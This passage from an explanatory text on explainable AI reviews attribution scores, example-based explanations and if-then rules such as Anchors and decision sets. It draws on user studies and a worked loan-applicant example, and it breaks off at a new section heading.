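An attribution can use a sign to show the direction of a feature's effect, like Ana's −2.0, or it can show only how important the feature was. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found in *CoAX* that this choice changes how people think. They first asked 20 university students to think aloud while predicting an AI's output, for example its assessment of a wine's quality, from five facts about the wine.

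Everyone who saw signed bars added up the bars on each side, often looking only at the biggest, and chose the side with the larger total. People who saw unsigned bars used three strategies. Some looked at the values of the most important features and tried to remember similar cases. Others guessed each bar's direction from past cases and then added the bars up. A few looked for patterns in the bars alone and ignored the wine's actual values, which can't work reliably because a feature's importance depends on its value. Other people got confused, gave up on the explanation and relied on the few facts they thought mattered in general.

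A larger online study followed, with 335 people and three kinds of data. (Another 165 failed a check on whether they could read the display, so these results describe people who had already shown that they could.) After ten practice cases, participants predicted the AI's answers both with and without the bars in front of them. These are the percentages they got right, with two possible answers in each case:

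| Task | Signed bars shown | Unsigned bars shown | Trained with signed bars, tested without | Trained with unsigned bars, tested without | Never saw bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 86 | 80 | 80 | 74 | 68 |
| Wine quality | 84 | 65 | 67 | 69 | 61 |
| Forest type | 95 | 62 | 57 | 59 | 58 |

Rawshan and colleagues describe signed bars as marginally better than unsigned ones. That fits the income task, but the gap was 18 points in the wine task and 33 in the forest task. This advantage is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because signed scores add up to the prediction, or nearly so, and anyone who compares the two sides is more or less reading off the answer. People did this almost perfectly in the forest task, but without the bars they did no better than people who had never seen any, so the bars had helped them answer without teaching them. The results were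 more encouraging in the income and wine tasks, where people trained with bars of either kind kept some advantage after losing them.

To find out which strategies the online participants used, Rawshan and colleagues wrote a computer model of each strategy, with a limited memory for past cases, and looked for the one that best matched each person's answers. With unsigned bars on screen, between 22 and 35 per cent of sessions best matched a strategy that ignored the bars. The most accurate strategy was to guess the direction of each bar and add them up. These findings are inferences, since nobody asked the online participants what they were doing. By one of the two measures of fit, an ordinary neural network also matched the answers to signed bars better than the strategy models did. But the findings agree with what the students said aloud, and they give designers a good reason to show direction.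 Rawshan and colleagues also suggest tutorials that teach the better strategies, but have not yet tested them.

### Mistaking the scores for causes or shares

People's plans can show that they have read a score as a cause. The Vancouver participant, for example, preferred dieting to the gym because weight had the higher score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, explains why this inference fails. Most attribution methods measure association relative to a chosen reference. Treating the scores as the effects of changing something in the world requires further assumptions about how the data arose, which designers seldom state and which seldom hold.

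Jin and colleagues' remedy is a warning, and the best evidence that something like it works comes from the chatbot in *Explanation Navigator*. The chatbot's warnings, together with a second explanation, helped people recognise unsupported conclusions from both feature scores and feature-shape curves, though the test covered unsupported conclusions in general and not just causal ones.

Others read the scores as shares of a total. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) studied explanations of a cancer risk calculator with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Some explanations used SHAP. Others used occlusion, a simpler method that resets one feature at a time to a healthy baseline and reports the change in predicted risk. One fictional patient had a predicted risk of 31.9 per cent. According to the occlusion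 explanation, difficulty swallowing had raised her risk by 30.8 points, her age by 28.7, indigestion by 22.1, heavy smoking by 17.7 and loss of appetite by 11.3. Each figure is correct by itself, but together they add up to more than 110 points because the symptoms reinforce one another and occlusion counts their joint effect several times.

Participants could usually pick out the most important feature, but they had more trouble choosing what its percentage meant from four descriptions. For SHAP, both groups did about as well as chance, and for occlusion, only the medical students did reliably better than chance. Specialists in other fields also have trouble. Experts consulted for *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, called a SHAP plot "uninformative" and "too difficult for me", although one thought it would show customers where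 to inquire further.

Writing the scores out as sentences may help. On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated their understanding of occlusion sentences at 6.6 on average, compared with 5.5 for the same scores in a chart and 5.6 for SHAP charts. Medical students found the occlusion sentences and charts about equally clear. These ratings measure only how well people felt they understood. The study also didn't test SHAP sentences, because the researchers couldn't find an understandable way to put SHAP's averaging into words.

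### When the methods disagree

SHAP, occlusion and LIME can give different values for Ana's income under the new formula even when all three work correctly. SHAP gives it +0.1, which counts slightly in her favour. Occlusion gives it −0.4, because resetting her income to the average would remove the one-point deduction and otherwise lower her score by only 0.6. LIME can produce either answer, depending on how it weights the variations it makes by randomly switching Ana's figures to average ones. The coefficient for income is +0.1 if every variation has the same weight, and close to −0.4 if nearly all the weight goes to variations that differ from Ana in one figure.

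This happens often with real models. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had run into disagreements. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Disagreement was generally worse for data with more features, and for news articles most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. But LIME and SHAP agreed well on images when both scored the same large patches. When data scientists had to choose between conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of their answers they either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

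Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct is usually the wrong question, because each defines importance differently. Even different versions of SHAP can give different scores. If high earners tend to have lower debts, Ana's income is also evidence about her debt share. One version includes that evidence in the score for income, while another calculates the scores as if income and debt share were unrelated. The two versions give the same scores only if the features are independent.

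LIME's explanations also depend partly on chance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in LIME, including the random choice of variations, although Ribeiro and colleagues had considered the method fairly robust to this randomness. A lender can check by running LIME several times on the same applicant and comparing the explanations.

Even if explanation methods agreed on which features mattered, another model could make the same predictions using different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made identical predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of comparisons, at least one of the three most important features differed, and in 8 per cent all three did. Neither explanation was wrong, because the models had reached the same answer in different ways. If Ana's lender replaced its model, she might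 get the same refusal with new reasons, and could reasonably wonder whether the old ones had been made up.

To deal with this, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions for researchers to report. Ana doesn't need most of it, but she needs to know the comparison behind her scores, which the lender can include in the explanation: "Compared with the average applicant, your debt share lowered your score by 2.5 points." The lender should also choose its method before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick whichever explanation makes a refusal look best. A second method is still a useful check. SHAP, LIME and occlusion all rank Ana's debt share first and show it lowering her score, so the lender can tell her that with some confidence. They disagree on whether her income helped, so for income the lender should tell her about the one-point deduction instead of giving her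 a score.

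## Explaining with similar and typical cases

Attribution methods can disagree about whether Ana's income helped her application. Showing her a past applicant's file avoids this problem, because the file contains only figures and an outcome, which she can compare with her own. But the lender may have thousands of files and can show her only a few, so her conclusions will depend on which ones the software picks.

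### Finding the nearest cases

The simplest method is called nearest neighbours. The software measures how far each past case is from the user's and shows the closest few. For Ana, the distance could be

distance = √[ (income gap / 10)² + (debt share gap / 10)² + (years gap / 3)² ]

The divisors put the three features on a common scale. If applicants typically differ by about 10 thousand in income, 10 points in debt share and 3 years in the job, each of those gaps counts as one unit.

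Suppose three past applicants have agreed to let the lender show their figures. The table gives their distances from Ana, whose figures are 46, 40 and 5. It also gives the distances without scaling, first with incomes in thousands and then with incomes written in full, as 46,000 instead of 46.

| Past applicant | Income, debt share, years | Score and outcome | Distance, scaled | Distance, unscaled | Distance, incomes in full |
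|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 45, 41, 5 | −1.2, refused | 0.14 | 1.4 | 1,000 |
| Cara | 48, 33, 5 | 0.7, approved | 0.73 | 7.3 | 2,000 |
| Dan | 46, 40, 1 | −2.9, refused | 1.33 | 4.0 | 4 |

If the lender shows Ana two cases, she sees a refusal and an approval with scaling, but two refusals without it. When incomes are written out in full, Dan becomes her nearest neighbour, although he has been in his job for only a year, because a gap of one thousand in income outweighs every other difference. The model is the same in all three columns. The Alan Turing Institute, in *Prototype and Criticism Models*, warns that the choice of distance measure strongly affects which cases the software selects, and that no measure may capture every similarity that matters. Microsoft's design guidance also warns against judging similarity by criteria that mean nothing to users. Ana may expect someone "like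 her" to share her age or trade, but the lender's formula includes neither.

Even a well-chosen neighbour does not show how much each feature matters. Cara earns more than Ana and owes less, and Ana cannot tell from Cara's file which difference got Cara the loan. The formula shows that Cara scores 1.6 points more than Ana, 0.2 from her income and 1.4 from her debt share. Without that breakdown, Ana might reasonably ask her employer for another 2 thousand a year. This would match Cara's income, but Ana would still be refused, with a score of −0.7.

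### Close to the user, far apart for the model

Ben is the person in the files most similar to Ana, but showing her his case could mislead her. Suppose the lender brings back its extra rule, which deducts a point from anyone with an income above 45 thousand and a debt share above 35 per cent. Ana loses the point, but Ben keeps it because he earns exactly 45 thousand. He then receives the same answer as Ana under a different part of the model, and nothing in his figures would show her this.

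Developers can reduce this problem by measuring distance inside the model. With a neural network, they can compare the internal numbers that the network computes for each case. With a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, they can count how many trees send two cases to the same endpoint. In a three-tree example from Karolczak (2025), two cases that share an endpoint in one tree are at a distance of 2/3, while two that share an endpoint in two trees are at a distance of 1/3. A forest that had learned the lender's extra rule would tend to separate Ana from Ben. However, the user can no longer see why two cases count as close, because the reason lies in the trees and not in the figures on the screen.

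### Typical cases

A prototype has to represent a whole group, so the software looks for a case that is close to many others. The standard formulation is the k-medoids problem, as Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), in *This part looks alike this*, explain. From all the real cases, choose a fixed number as prototypes so that the following total is as small as possible:

total = Σ (distance from each case to its nearest prototype)

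A lender might refuse five applicants who differ only in their debt shares of 38, 40, 41, 55 and 57 per cent. If it wants one prototype, the best choice is the applicant with 41, whose distances to the others add up to 34, the smallest possible total. No applicant has the average debt share, 46.2 per cent. If the lender wants two prototypes, it can choose 40 and 55, and the distances from each applicant to the nearer prototype add up to 5. Trying every combination takes too long with thousands of cases, so software usually adds prototypes one at a time, each time choosing the case that reduces the total most.

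Several prototypes for a group can be more informative than one. A Vancouver participant who saw differently coloured pictures of the same bird species worked out that they showed the male and the female.

### Cases that the prototypes miss

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough, because people also need to know what the prototypes leave out. Their method, MMD-critic, chooses prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the whole dataset, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two collections of data differ. It also selects "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

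It starts from a closeness score k, which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. With n cases and m prototypes, it looks for the prototypes that maximise

(2 / nm) × Σ k(case, prototype) − (1 / m²) × Σ k(prototype, prototype)

The first part rewards prototypes that are close to many cases, and the second penalizes prototypes that are close to one another. For example, ten refused applicants might include four with heavy debts, four who have just started a job and two with very low incomes. For simplicity, closeness is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. One prototype from each of the two larger groups gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Two from the same larger group would give 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the method picks one from each.

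To find criticisms, it calculates for each case

(average closeness to all cases) − (average closeness to the prototypes)

and looks for results far from zero. For the applicants with low incomes this is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, and for the other eight it is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. One of the two on low incomes becomes the criticism. (A further term keeps several criticisms from being alike.) If the lender had asked for three prototypes, however, the same person would have been the third. Whether someone is "typical" or an "exception" can therefore depend on a number that the designer picked. ProtoDash, a later method described in *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), gives prototypes unequal weights, so one that stands for many cases can count for more.

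The evidence that criticisms help people is very weak. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides for a journal club, reports the results of Kim and colleagues' pilot study. Participants saw six groups of animal photographs, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to assign a new photograph to one of them. They were right 87.5 per cent of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75 per cent with prototypes alone, 55 per cent with a random sample and 56 per cent with all the photographs. Criticisms also slowed them down, from 1.04 to 1.37 minutes a question. But the study had only four participants, which Jitkrittum lists among the open questions, and their scores varied so much that the 12.5-point gain could easily be due to chance.

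In the self-driving car task in Jin and colleagues' study, participants complained that similar and typical examples told them nothing about driving at night or about a dog running into the road. This is evidence that people want examples of rare dangers, because typical cases can't reassure them about those.

### Players of a drawing game

The largest experiment on examples took place on QuickDraw, an online game in which a neural network tries to recognise what the player is drawing. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, showed 1,150 players one of two kinds of explanation, both made of drawings from the network's training data. "Normative" explanations showed how other people had drawn the thing the player was asked to draw. "Comparative" explanations showed drawings of other things that resembled the player's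 own. (Jin and colleagues describe the normative drawings as similar examples, while other researchers call them prototypes, so lay users are not alone in mixing up the two.)

When the network failed to recognise a drawing, players who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve players' opinions of the system. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limits and surprised players.

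The study measured what people felt about the system, so it does not show that designers should prefer normative examples. The network had just failed, and the explanation that made it look more capable may simply have been more flattering. A player who learns that the network confuses two kinds of drawing has learned something useful, even if their opinion of it drops. Examples can also strongly affect feelings. One of the Vancouver participants said the performance figures had appealed to their brain, but reading about a similar person who had diabetes "kind of got me in the gut". Until then, they had thought they were too young to get the disease.

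### How near neighbours can hide an error

Suppose a model misreads a badly written 4 as a 7. If the software explains this by showing the nearest neighbours among the 7s, it will pick unusual 7s that look like a 4, and the mistake will seem reasonable. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) proposes showing more representative examples instead.

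Ford and Keane's method uses LIME to find the patches that matter in 1,000 images of each digit, then discards those that matter little across the digit as a whole. It makes a prototype by taking the median brightness of each pixel over all the training images of that digit. Finally, it shows the three training images that differ least from the prototype within the important patches. The formula for choosing these images compares them with the prototype, not with the user's image, so they are closer to typical examples than to similar ones, although Ford and Keane call them neighbours. This fits measurements on 100 test images, where the method's choices were further from the user's image than ordinary neighbours were (6.87 against 4.92) but nearer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55).

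Ford and Keane tested the method on 98 native English speakers using handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Participants judged whether the model was right about each of 36 images, half of which it had misclassified. One group saw three ordinary nearest neighbours with each image, and the other saw three images chosen by the new method.

| Measure | Ordinary neighbours | Feature-guided selection |
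|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's wrong answers (1 to 5, lower is better) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of the model's right answers (1 to 5, higher is better) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Judgements that were correct | 65 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 21 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Time per image | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

In Ford and Keane's study, the new method made people more suspicious of wrong answers without making them doubt right ones. The improvement was modest, but the method also took people less time. Participants did not find the explanations more helpful, and their trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly, so asking only for opinions would have missed the benefit.

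This finding may not carry over to loans. A digit that looks nothing like a typical 7 probably isn't one, but the lender may have scored an applicant correctly even if they don't resemble a typical refusal. Ana, for example, is quite unlike the lender's typical refusal and still falls short of the pass mark. The lender can learn from the study that neighbours drawn only from the refused applicants tend to make any refusal look right. It can avoid this by showing Cara next to Ben.

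### Adjusting a case step by step

Estate agents have long adjusted for differences between similar cases, like those between Ana and Cara. To value a house, they find a similar one with a known price, called a comparable, and add or subtract money for each difference. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) turns this method into a form of explanation in which the model supplies the adjustments.

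One of their screens shows a comparable house with a known price of $600,000. Reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet subtracts $76,800, improving its condition by one grade adds $2,800, and moving it from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from the city centre adds $44,800. The house then matches the one being valued, at about $570,700. The last adjustment is surprisingly large for a twentieth of a mile. A user can notice this and question the model because the screen shows each step, not just the two houses side by side.

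To build such a path, the software fits a chain of straight lines to the model's predictions between the two houses. It balances faithfulness to the model against four aims that make the path easier to follow: few features should change at each step, no feature should change twice, values should not go up and then down again, and the steps should be about equal in size. Giving these aims more weight makes the path less faithful.

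With the lender's original formula, the path from Cara to Ana has two steps. Lowering Cara's income to Ana's reduces her score from 0.7 to 0.5, and raising her debt share to Ana's reduces it to −0.9. A path from Ben would reveal even more under the extra rule, because raising his income by one thousand to match Ana's would *lower* his score by 0.9. Ana would surely ask why, and the answer is the extra rule, which neither a bar chart nor Ben's file could show her.

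Zhang and colleagues first watched 25 students use different versions. People who saw plain comparables often relied on only the nearest one or two. They also used the model's errors. When its predictions for all the comparables had been too low, one student raised their own estimate above its prediction for the new house. Several found the full step-by-step table overwhelming, but they could keep the steps hidden. One stopped opening them after a few practice cases had convinced him.

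In the main study, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries using one to four comparables. They gave a range they were 90 per cent sure contained the true figure. One group saw comparables alone, one also had a formula fitted to them, one had adjustments based on a single straight-line approximation, and one had the step-by-step adjustments. The step-by-step group made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other three groups, which did about equally well. Two comparables were better than one, but errors rose again with a fourth. Participants did not rate the step-by-step version as significantly more helpful or easier to use.

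The study tested whether people could estimate a price, which is different from understanding the model. The screen also showed an estimate, which was the average of the comparables' prices, adjusted where possible and weighted by similarity. One of the 25 students had only checked that the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then followed that estimate. The step-by-step group may have done better largely because the estimate they saw was better. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend their tool to lay users for everyday tasks, since less technical participants could struggle with its spreadsheet. For Ana, the two steps from Cara would fit in a sentence.

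Five property professionals also tried the explanations. They liked changing one feature at a time, which is how they work, but one pointed out that the houses along the path don't exist and have no market price. They wanted these cases clearly labelled as hypothetical.

### Long files and mixed outcomes

Ana's file has three figures, but real files may have dozens, and reading several of them is tedious. One Vancouver participant dismissed similar and typical cases because they would have to read through other people's health records. Other participants suggested putting the cases in a table, like a shop's product comparison, with the user's own case in the first column and the important details highlighted. Ana's table could look like this.

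| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 46 | 45 | 48 |
| Debt share (per cent) | 40 | 41 | **33** |
| Years in job | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Outcome | Refused | Refused | Approved |
| Main difference from Ana | | None | Debt share, worth 1.4 of the 1.6 points between them |

The table marks the difference that had the biggest effect on the score. Marking the biggest difference in the raw figures would be risky, because which one is biggest would again depend on the units.

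Karolczak and Stefanowski mark what the user's case and its prototype have in common. They calculate SHAP scores for both cases, square them, convert each case's squared scores to shares of their total, and multiply the two shares for each feature. They call features with an above-average product "alike parts". For Ana and the typical refusal, only debt share would qualify, with a product of about 0.69 compared with less than 0.01 for each of the others. This result is sensible, but squaring removes the sign, so a feature that counted strongly for one applicant and strongly against the other would also be marked as shared. Karolczak and Stefanowski say that their method improves comprehension, but their experiments tested only the selection of cases and did not involve users.

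Similar cases with different outcomes confused some of the Vancouver participants, and a student learning to recognise birds may be better off with typical examples. For Ana, though, the different outcomes for Ben and Cara are useful because they show that people with figures not far from hers do get loans. The lender should keep both cases and explain the difference, or add a counterfactual that changes only Ana's debt share.

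### Other people's files

Ben and Cara agreed to appear as examples, but most applicants will not have been asked, and removing their names may not protect them. Ana could recognise a colleague from his five years in the job and his approximate income, and then learn from the file that his debt share is 41 per cent. Nearest neighbours are especially revealing because they are likely to be people in the user's own situation. Criticisms are also especially revealing, since an unusual file is easier to recognise.

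The lender could round the figures to the nearest five, giving Ben an income of 45 thousand and a debt share of 40 per cent, and Cara an income of 50 thousand and a debt share of 35 per cent. Rounding can move someone across the pass mark, so the lender would have to check that each rounded case still gets the outcome shown, as both do here.

The lender could also invent a case and run it through the model. An applicant with 47 thousand, 33 per cent and five years would score 0.6 and get the loan, and this example wouldn't reveal any real person's finances. But if Ana wants to know whether the lender treats similar people the same way, she needs to see what it decided for real applicants, because an invented case only shows what the formula would do.

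## Explaining with if-then rules

A rule covers everyone whose figures fall within its limits, whereas a past or invented case shows Ana only what the lender does with one set of figures. She can therefore apply the rule to people whose files she hasn't seen. The lender can use rules as its model from the start, fit them to a model it already has, or look for a single rule that covers Ana's own case.

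### Lists and sets of rules

Some learning algorithms produce a model that consists entirely of rules. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a rule list, which the software reads from the top until a line applies:

1. If debt share is at least 40 per cent and time in the job is at most five years, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is at least 45 thousand, approve.
3. Otherwise, if time in the job is at least eight years, approve.
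4. Otherwise, refuse.

Ana earns 46 thousand, so she would expect to get the loan if she read only the second line. But she was already refused under the first line. Each line applies only to people not covered by the lines above it, and *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) argues that this makes lists harder to understand the further down you read.

They propose decision sets instead, in which every rule stands alone and the order doesn't matter. Their software collects common combinations of conditions from the data, then looks for the set of rules R that maximises

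λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + … + λ₇f₇(R)

The first two terms reward having few rules and keeping them short. The next two penalize overlap, both between rules that give the same answer and between rules that give different answers. The fifth rewards having a rule for every possible answer, and the last two reward accuracy. The weights λ set how much each term counts.

A decision set also needs a default answer for people not covered by any rule, and a tie-break for when two rules disagree. The default or the tie-break decided between 14 and 22 per cent of cases in Lakkaraju and colleagues' data. A lender that showed applicants only the rules would therefore leave a sizeable minority of them with no explanation or with two that conflict.

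In a user study, people answered multiple-choice questions about decision sets 17 per cent more accurately and 22 per cent faster than questions about rule lists. When they described in their own words who would get a particular answer from the model, they mostly wrote separate conditions, whichever kind of model they had seen. This is correct only for sets, and their descriptions of sets were three times as accurate as their descriptions of lists. On all three datasets, the sets' predictions scored one to three points lower than those of random forests, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

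Even when a model is made of rules, reading them may not be enough to explain an answer. *No silver bullet* sets a stricter test, that a person can find, by hand, a smallest group of facts that guarantees the answer. Cara has an income of 48 thousand, a debt share of 33 per cent and five years in the job, and the second line of the list grants her a loan. Her income alone doesn't guarantee the loan, because the first line could still have refused her. Her income and debt share together guarantee it, whatever her time in the job. To work that out, she has to identify which facts stop the first line from applying to her.

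### A tree that imitates the formula

If the lender keeps its formula, it can fit a decision tree to the formula's answers and show people the tree as a surrogate. A small one might look like this:

- Is the debt share at least 38 per cent?
  - If yes: at least eight years in the job? Approve if yes, refuse if no.
  - If no: an income of at least 35 thousand? Approve if yes, refuse if no.

The tree agrees with the original formula about Ana, Ben, Cara, Dan and Ana's colleague, but it is wrong about Ana's sister. She has a debt share of 40 per cent and five years in the job, and the tree refuses her, while the formula gives her the loan because she earns 60 thousand. The tree's faithfulness on these six people is five out of six, or 83 per cent. The lender could add a question about income to that branch and approve anyone who earns at least 55 thousand. The tree would then be right about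 the sister but wrong about someone like her with a debt share of 50 per cent, whom the formula refuses with a score of −1.5. The formula lets a high income gradually make up for a high debt share, while a tree can only split each figure at fixed points.

Anyone can turn a decision tree into a set of rules by writing out each path. Researchers disagree about which is easier to read. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) favours trees, because each case follows exactly one path and no two rules can conflict. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) favours rule sets, because some short rule sets would need a much deeper tree to express. Both arguments are about structure rather than how readers behave. Developers can also fit decision sets as surrogates for another model. Lakkaraju, Kamar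 and colleagues (2019) do this with software that balances faithfulness to the original model against simplicity and lack of ambiguity.

People may not remember a decision tree for long. In *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people used surrogate explanations to predict a neural network's answers about wine or mushrooms. Those who had learned from a tree did significantly worse when they had to recall it than when they could read it.

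### Anchors: one rule for one person

A surrogate has to imitate the whole model, which may be too complicated for any short set of rules. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had earlier developed LIME, instead look for a single rule that "anchors" one prediction (*Anchors*, 2018). As long as the rule's conditions hold, changing the other features almost never changes the prediction. For example, a classifier of film reviews almost always predicted "positive" when a sentence contained both "not" and "bad".

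Two numbers describe a rule A:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A )

coverage(A) = P( z meets A )

Here x is the user's case, z is a case drawn at random, and f gives the model's answer. Precision is the share of cases matching the rule that get the same answer as the user's case, and coverage is the share of all cases that match the rule.

A rule for Ana could be *if the debt share is at least 40 per cent and the applicant has been in the job for at most five years, then the application is refused*. If the software draws 100 applicants who match the rule's conditions and the formula refuses 96 of them, the estimated precision is 0.96. The four who are not refused must all earn at least 55 thousand, because nobody who matches the conditions can reach the pass mark with a lower income.

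Ribeiro and colleagues look for the rule with the largest coverage that satisfies

P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

They set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05, so the software must be 95 per cent sure that the rule is right at least 95 per cent of the time. Trying every rule would take too long, so the search builds rules up:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to everyone.
2. Make candidates by adding one condition that is true of the user.
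3. Draw matching cases for the candidates and ask the model about them. Spend most of the draws on the current leader and its closest rival, since the others matter less.
4. Keep the best ten candidates and add another condition to each.
5. Return the rule with the largest coverage among those that pass the test. Drop any candidate that already covers less than the best rule found, because extra conditions can only shrink it.

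With some invented figures for the lender's applicants, Ana's search might go as follows.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| At most five years in the job | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Debt share at least 40 per cent | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Both of these | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Both, and income under 55 thousand | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The software would choose the fourth rule, but it would need more than 100 draws to do so, because a rule with 96 refusals in 100 could easily have a true precision of 0.92. A lender that insisted on a rule with no exceptions would get the fifth, which is longer and covers fewer people. *ReasonX* (2026) also reports that, across 100 test cases, raising the precision required of Anchors made its rules longer and less general. Ribeiro and colleagues' explanations took from a few seconds to a few minutes each, and *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the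 search by reusing earlier rules.

A rule's precision measures how often it agrees with the model, which may be wrong. In the study behind *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (2024), participants saw a rule under which an AI would classify mushrooms as edible "with 97.2% certainty". A reader could mistake that figure for the chance that the mushroom is safe to eat.

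### Reading "if" as "only if"

An applicant with an income of 40 thousand, a debt share of 39 per cent and four years in the job falls outside Ana's rule but scores −1.8, which is worse than Ana's score. Someone who knows only the rule may wrongly conclude that this applicant will get the loan. Assuming that everyone outside a refusal rule gets approved is what logicians call the inverse error. Like Ana's earlier rule, this one gives no information about the people it doesn't cover.

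*Editable XAI* (2026) screened participants for mistakes of this kind. It showed them a rule about age, working hours and income and asked whether "Only people over 40 can be classified as High Income" was true. Lenders can't screen their applicants for such mistakes, and the thresholds in a rule make them more likely. The Alan Turing Institute warns that Anchors has to cut continuous features into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds. Each percentage point lowers Ana's score by 0.2, both above and below 40 per cent, but her rule mentions 40 per cent, so she may think that something changes there.

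Two anchors can also contradict each other. Ana's sister might receive the rule *income at least 55 thousand and debt share at most 40 per cent: approved*, but also meet both conditions of Ana's rule, which predicts a refusal. If the sisters compared letters, they could reasonably think that one letter was a mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts possible but unlikely. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their set-up with three datasets and four kinds of model, and found conflicting anchors in every combination.

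Anchors are least useful for people close to the pass mark. An applicant with Ana's income and time in the job but a debt share of 36 per cent scores −0.1. Another 1 thousand in income would get her the loan, so a rule without exceptions has to match her figures almost exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues give a real example from a model that predicts salaries. The model made its prediction with only 57 per cent confidence, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including the person's country, race, occupation and age.

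### Who used the anchors correctly

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted a model's answers to ten new cases before seeing any explanations, ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. They were told to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". One model predicted people's income and another predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again.

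| Explanations seen | Income: cases answered | Income: answers correct | Rearrest: cases answered | Rearrest: answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 55 | 64 | 83 |
| One from LIME | 89 | 68 | 55 | 98 |
| One anchor | 43 | 100 | 25 | 98 |
| Two from LIME | 79 | 90 | 63 | 73 |
| Two anchors | 62 | 87 | 45 | 96 |

After seeing one anchor, students answered about 43 in every 100 income questions and got all of those right. With LIME, they got about 61 right and 28 wrong. They were also faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per income prediction compared with 28.5 with LIME. Seeing a second anchor led them to answer more income questions and make more mistakes.

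The study shows that people can recognise where a rule stops applying, but Ana might not, since the students in it knew about models and were told to use an "I don't know" button. Later results have been mixed. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a 2020 experiment by Hase and Bansal in which LIME helped people predict a model's answers from tables of data better than Anchors did.

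### What slows readers down

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured which kinds of complexity in rules slow readers down the most. The researchers recruited 600 crowd workers and analysed the answers of 452. Some participants saw rules about an alien's tastes in food, facts about the alien's situation and a recommended meal, and checked whether the meal fitted the rules. Others did the same with alien medicines. The alien setting meant that nobody could rely on what they already knew.

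The following year, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people and analysed results from 367 of them. They added two tasks, one in which participants worked out a suitable recommendation themselves and one in which they decided whether changing one fact would change the answer. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for people who answered correctly.

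| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues: food | Medicine | Lage and colleagues: food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out in place, not named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

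New concepts added the most time per item in both studies. The lender would introduce one by writing "a stretched borrower is someone with a debt share of at least 38 per cent and an income of at most 50 thousand" and then "refuse stretched borrowers with at most five years in the job". People were faster when each rule spelled the conditions out, even though this made the lines longer, possibly because they then needed only one line instead of two. Both teams had expected definitions to help. Repeating conditions had little effect, and in the later study the effect was not statistically significant. Designers may therefore save readers more time by avoiding new concepts than by avoiding repetition.

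The evidence on length is less consistent. Lage and colleagues found a statistically clear effect of length in only one of the two settings, and their text and table differ on which one. Complexity had little effect on accuracy in either study, probably because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. Lage and colleagues also excluded more than half of their recruits, nearly all for failing practice questions. Many were probably rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules too hard, and a lender's applicants will include people like them.

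### Too short or too long

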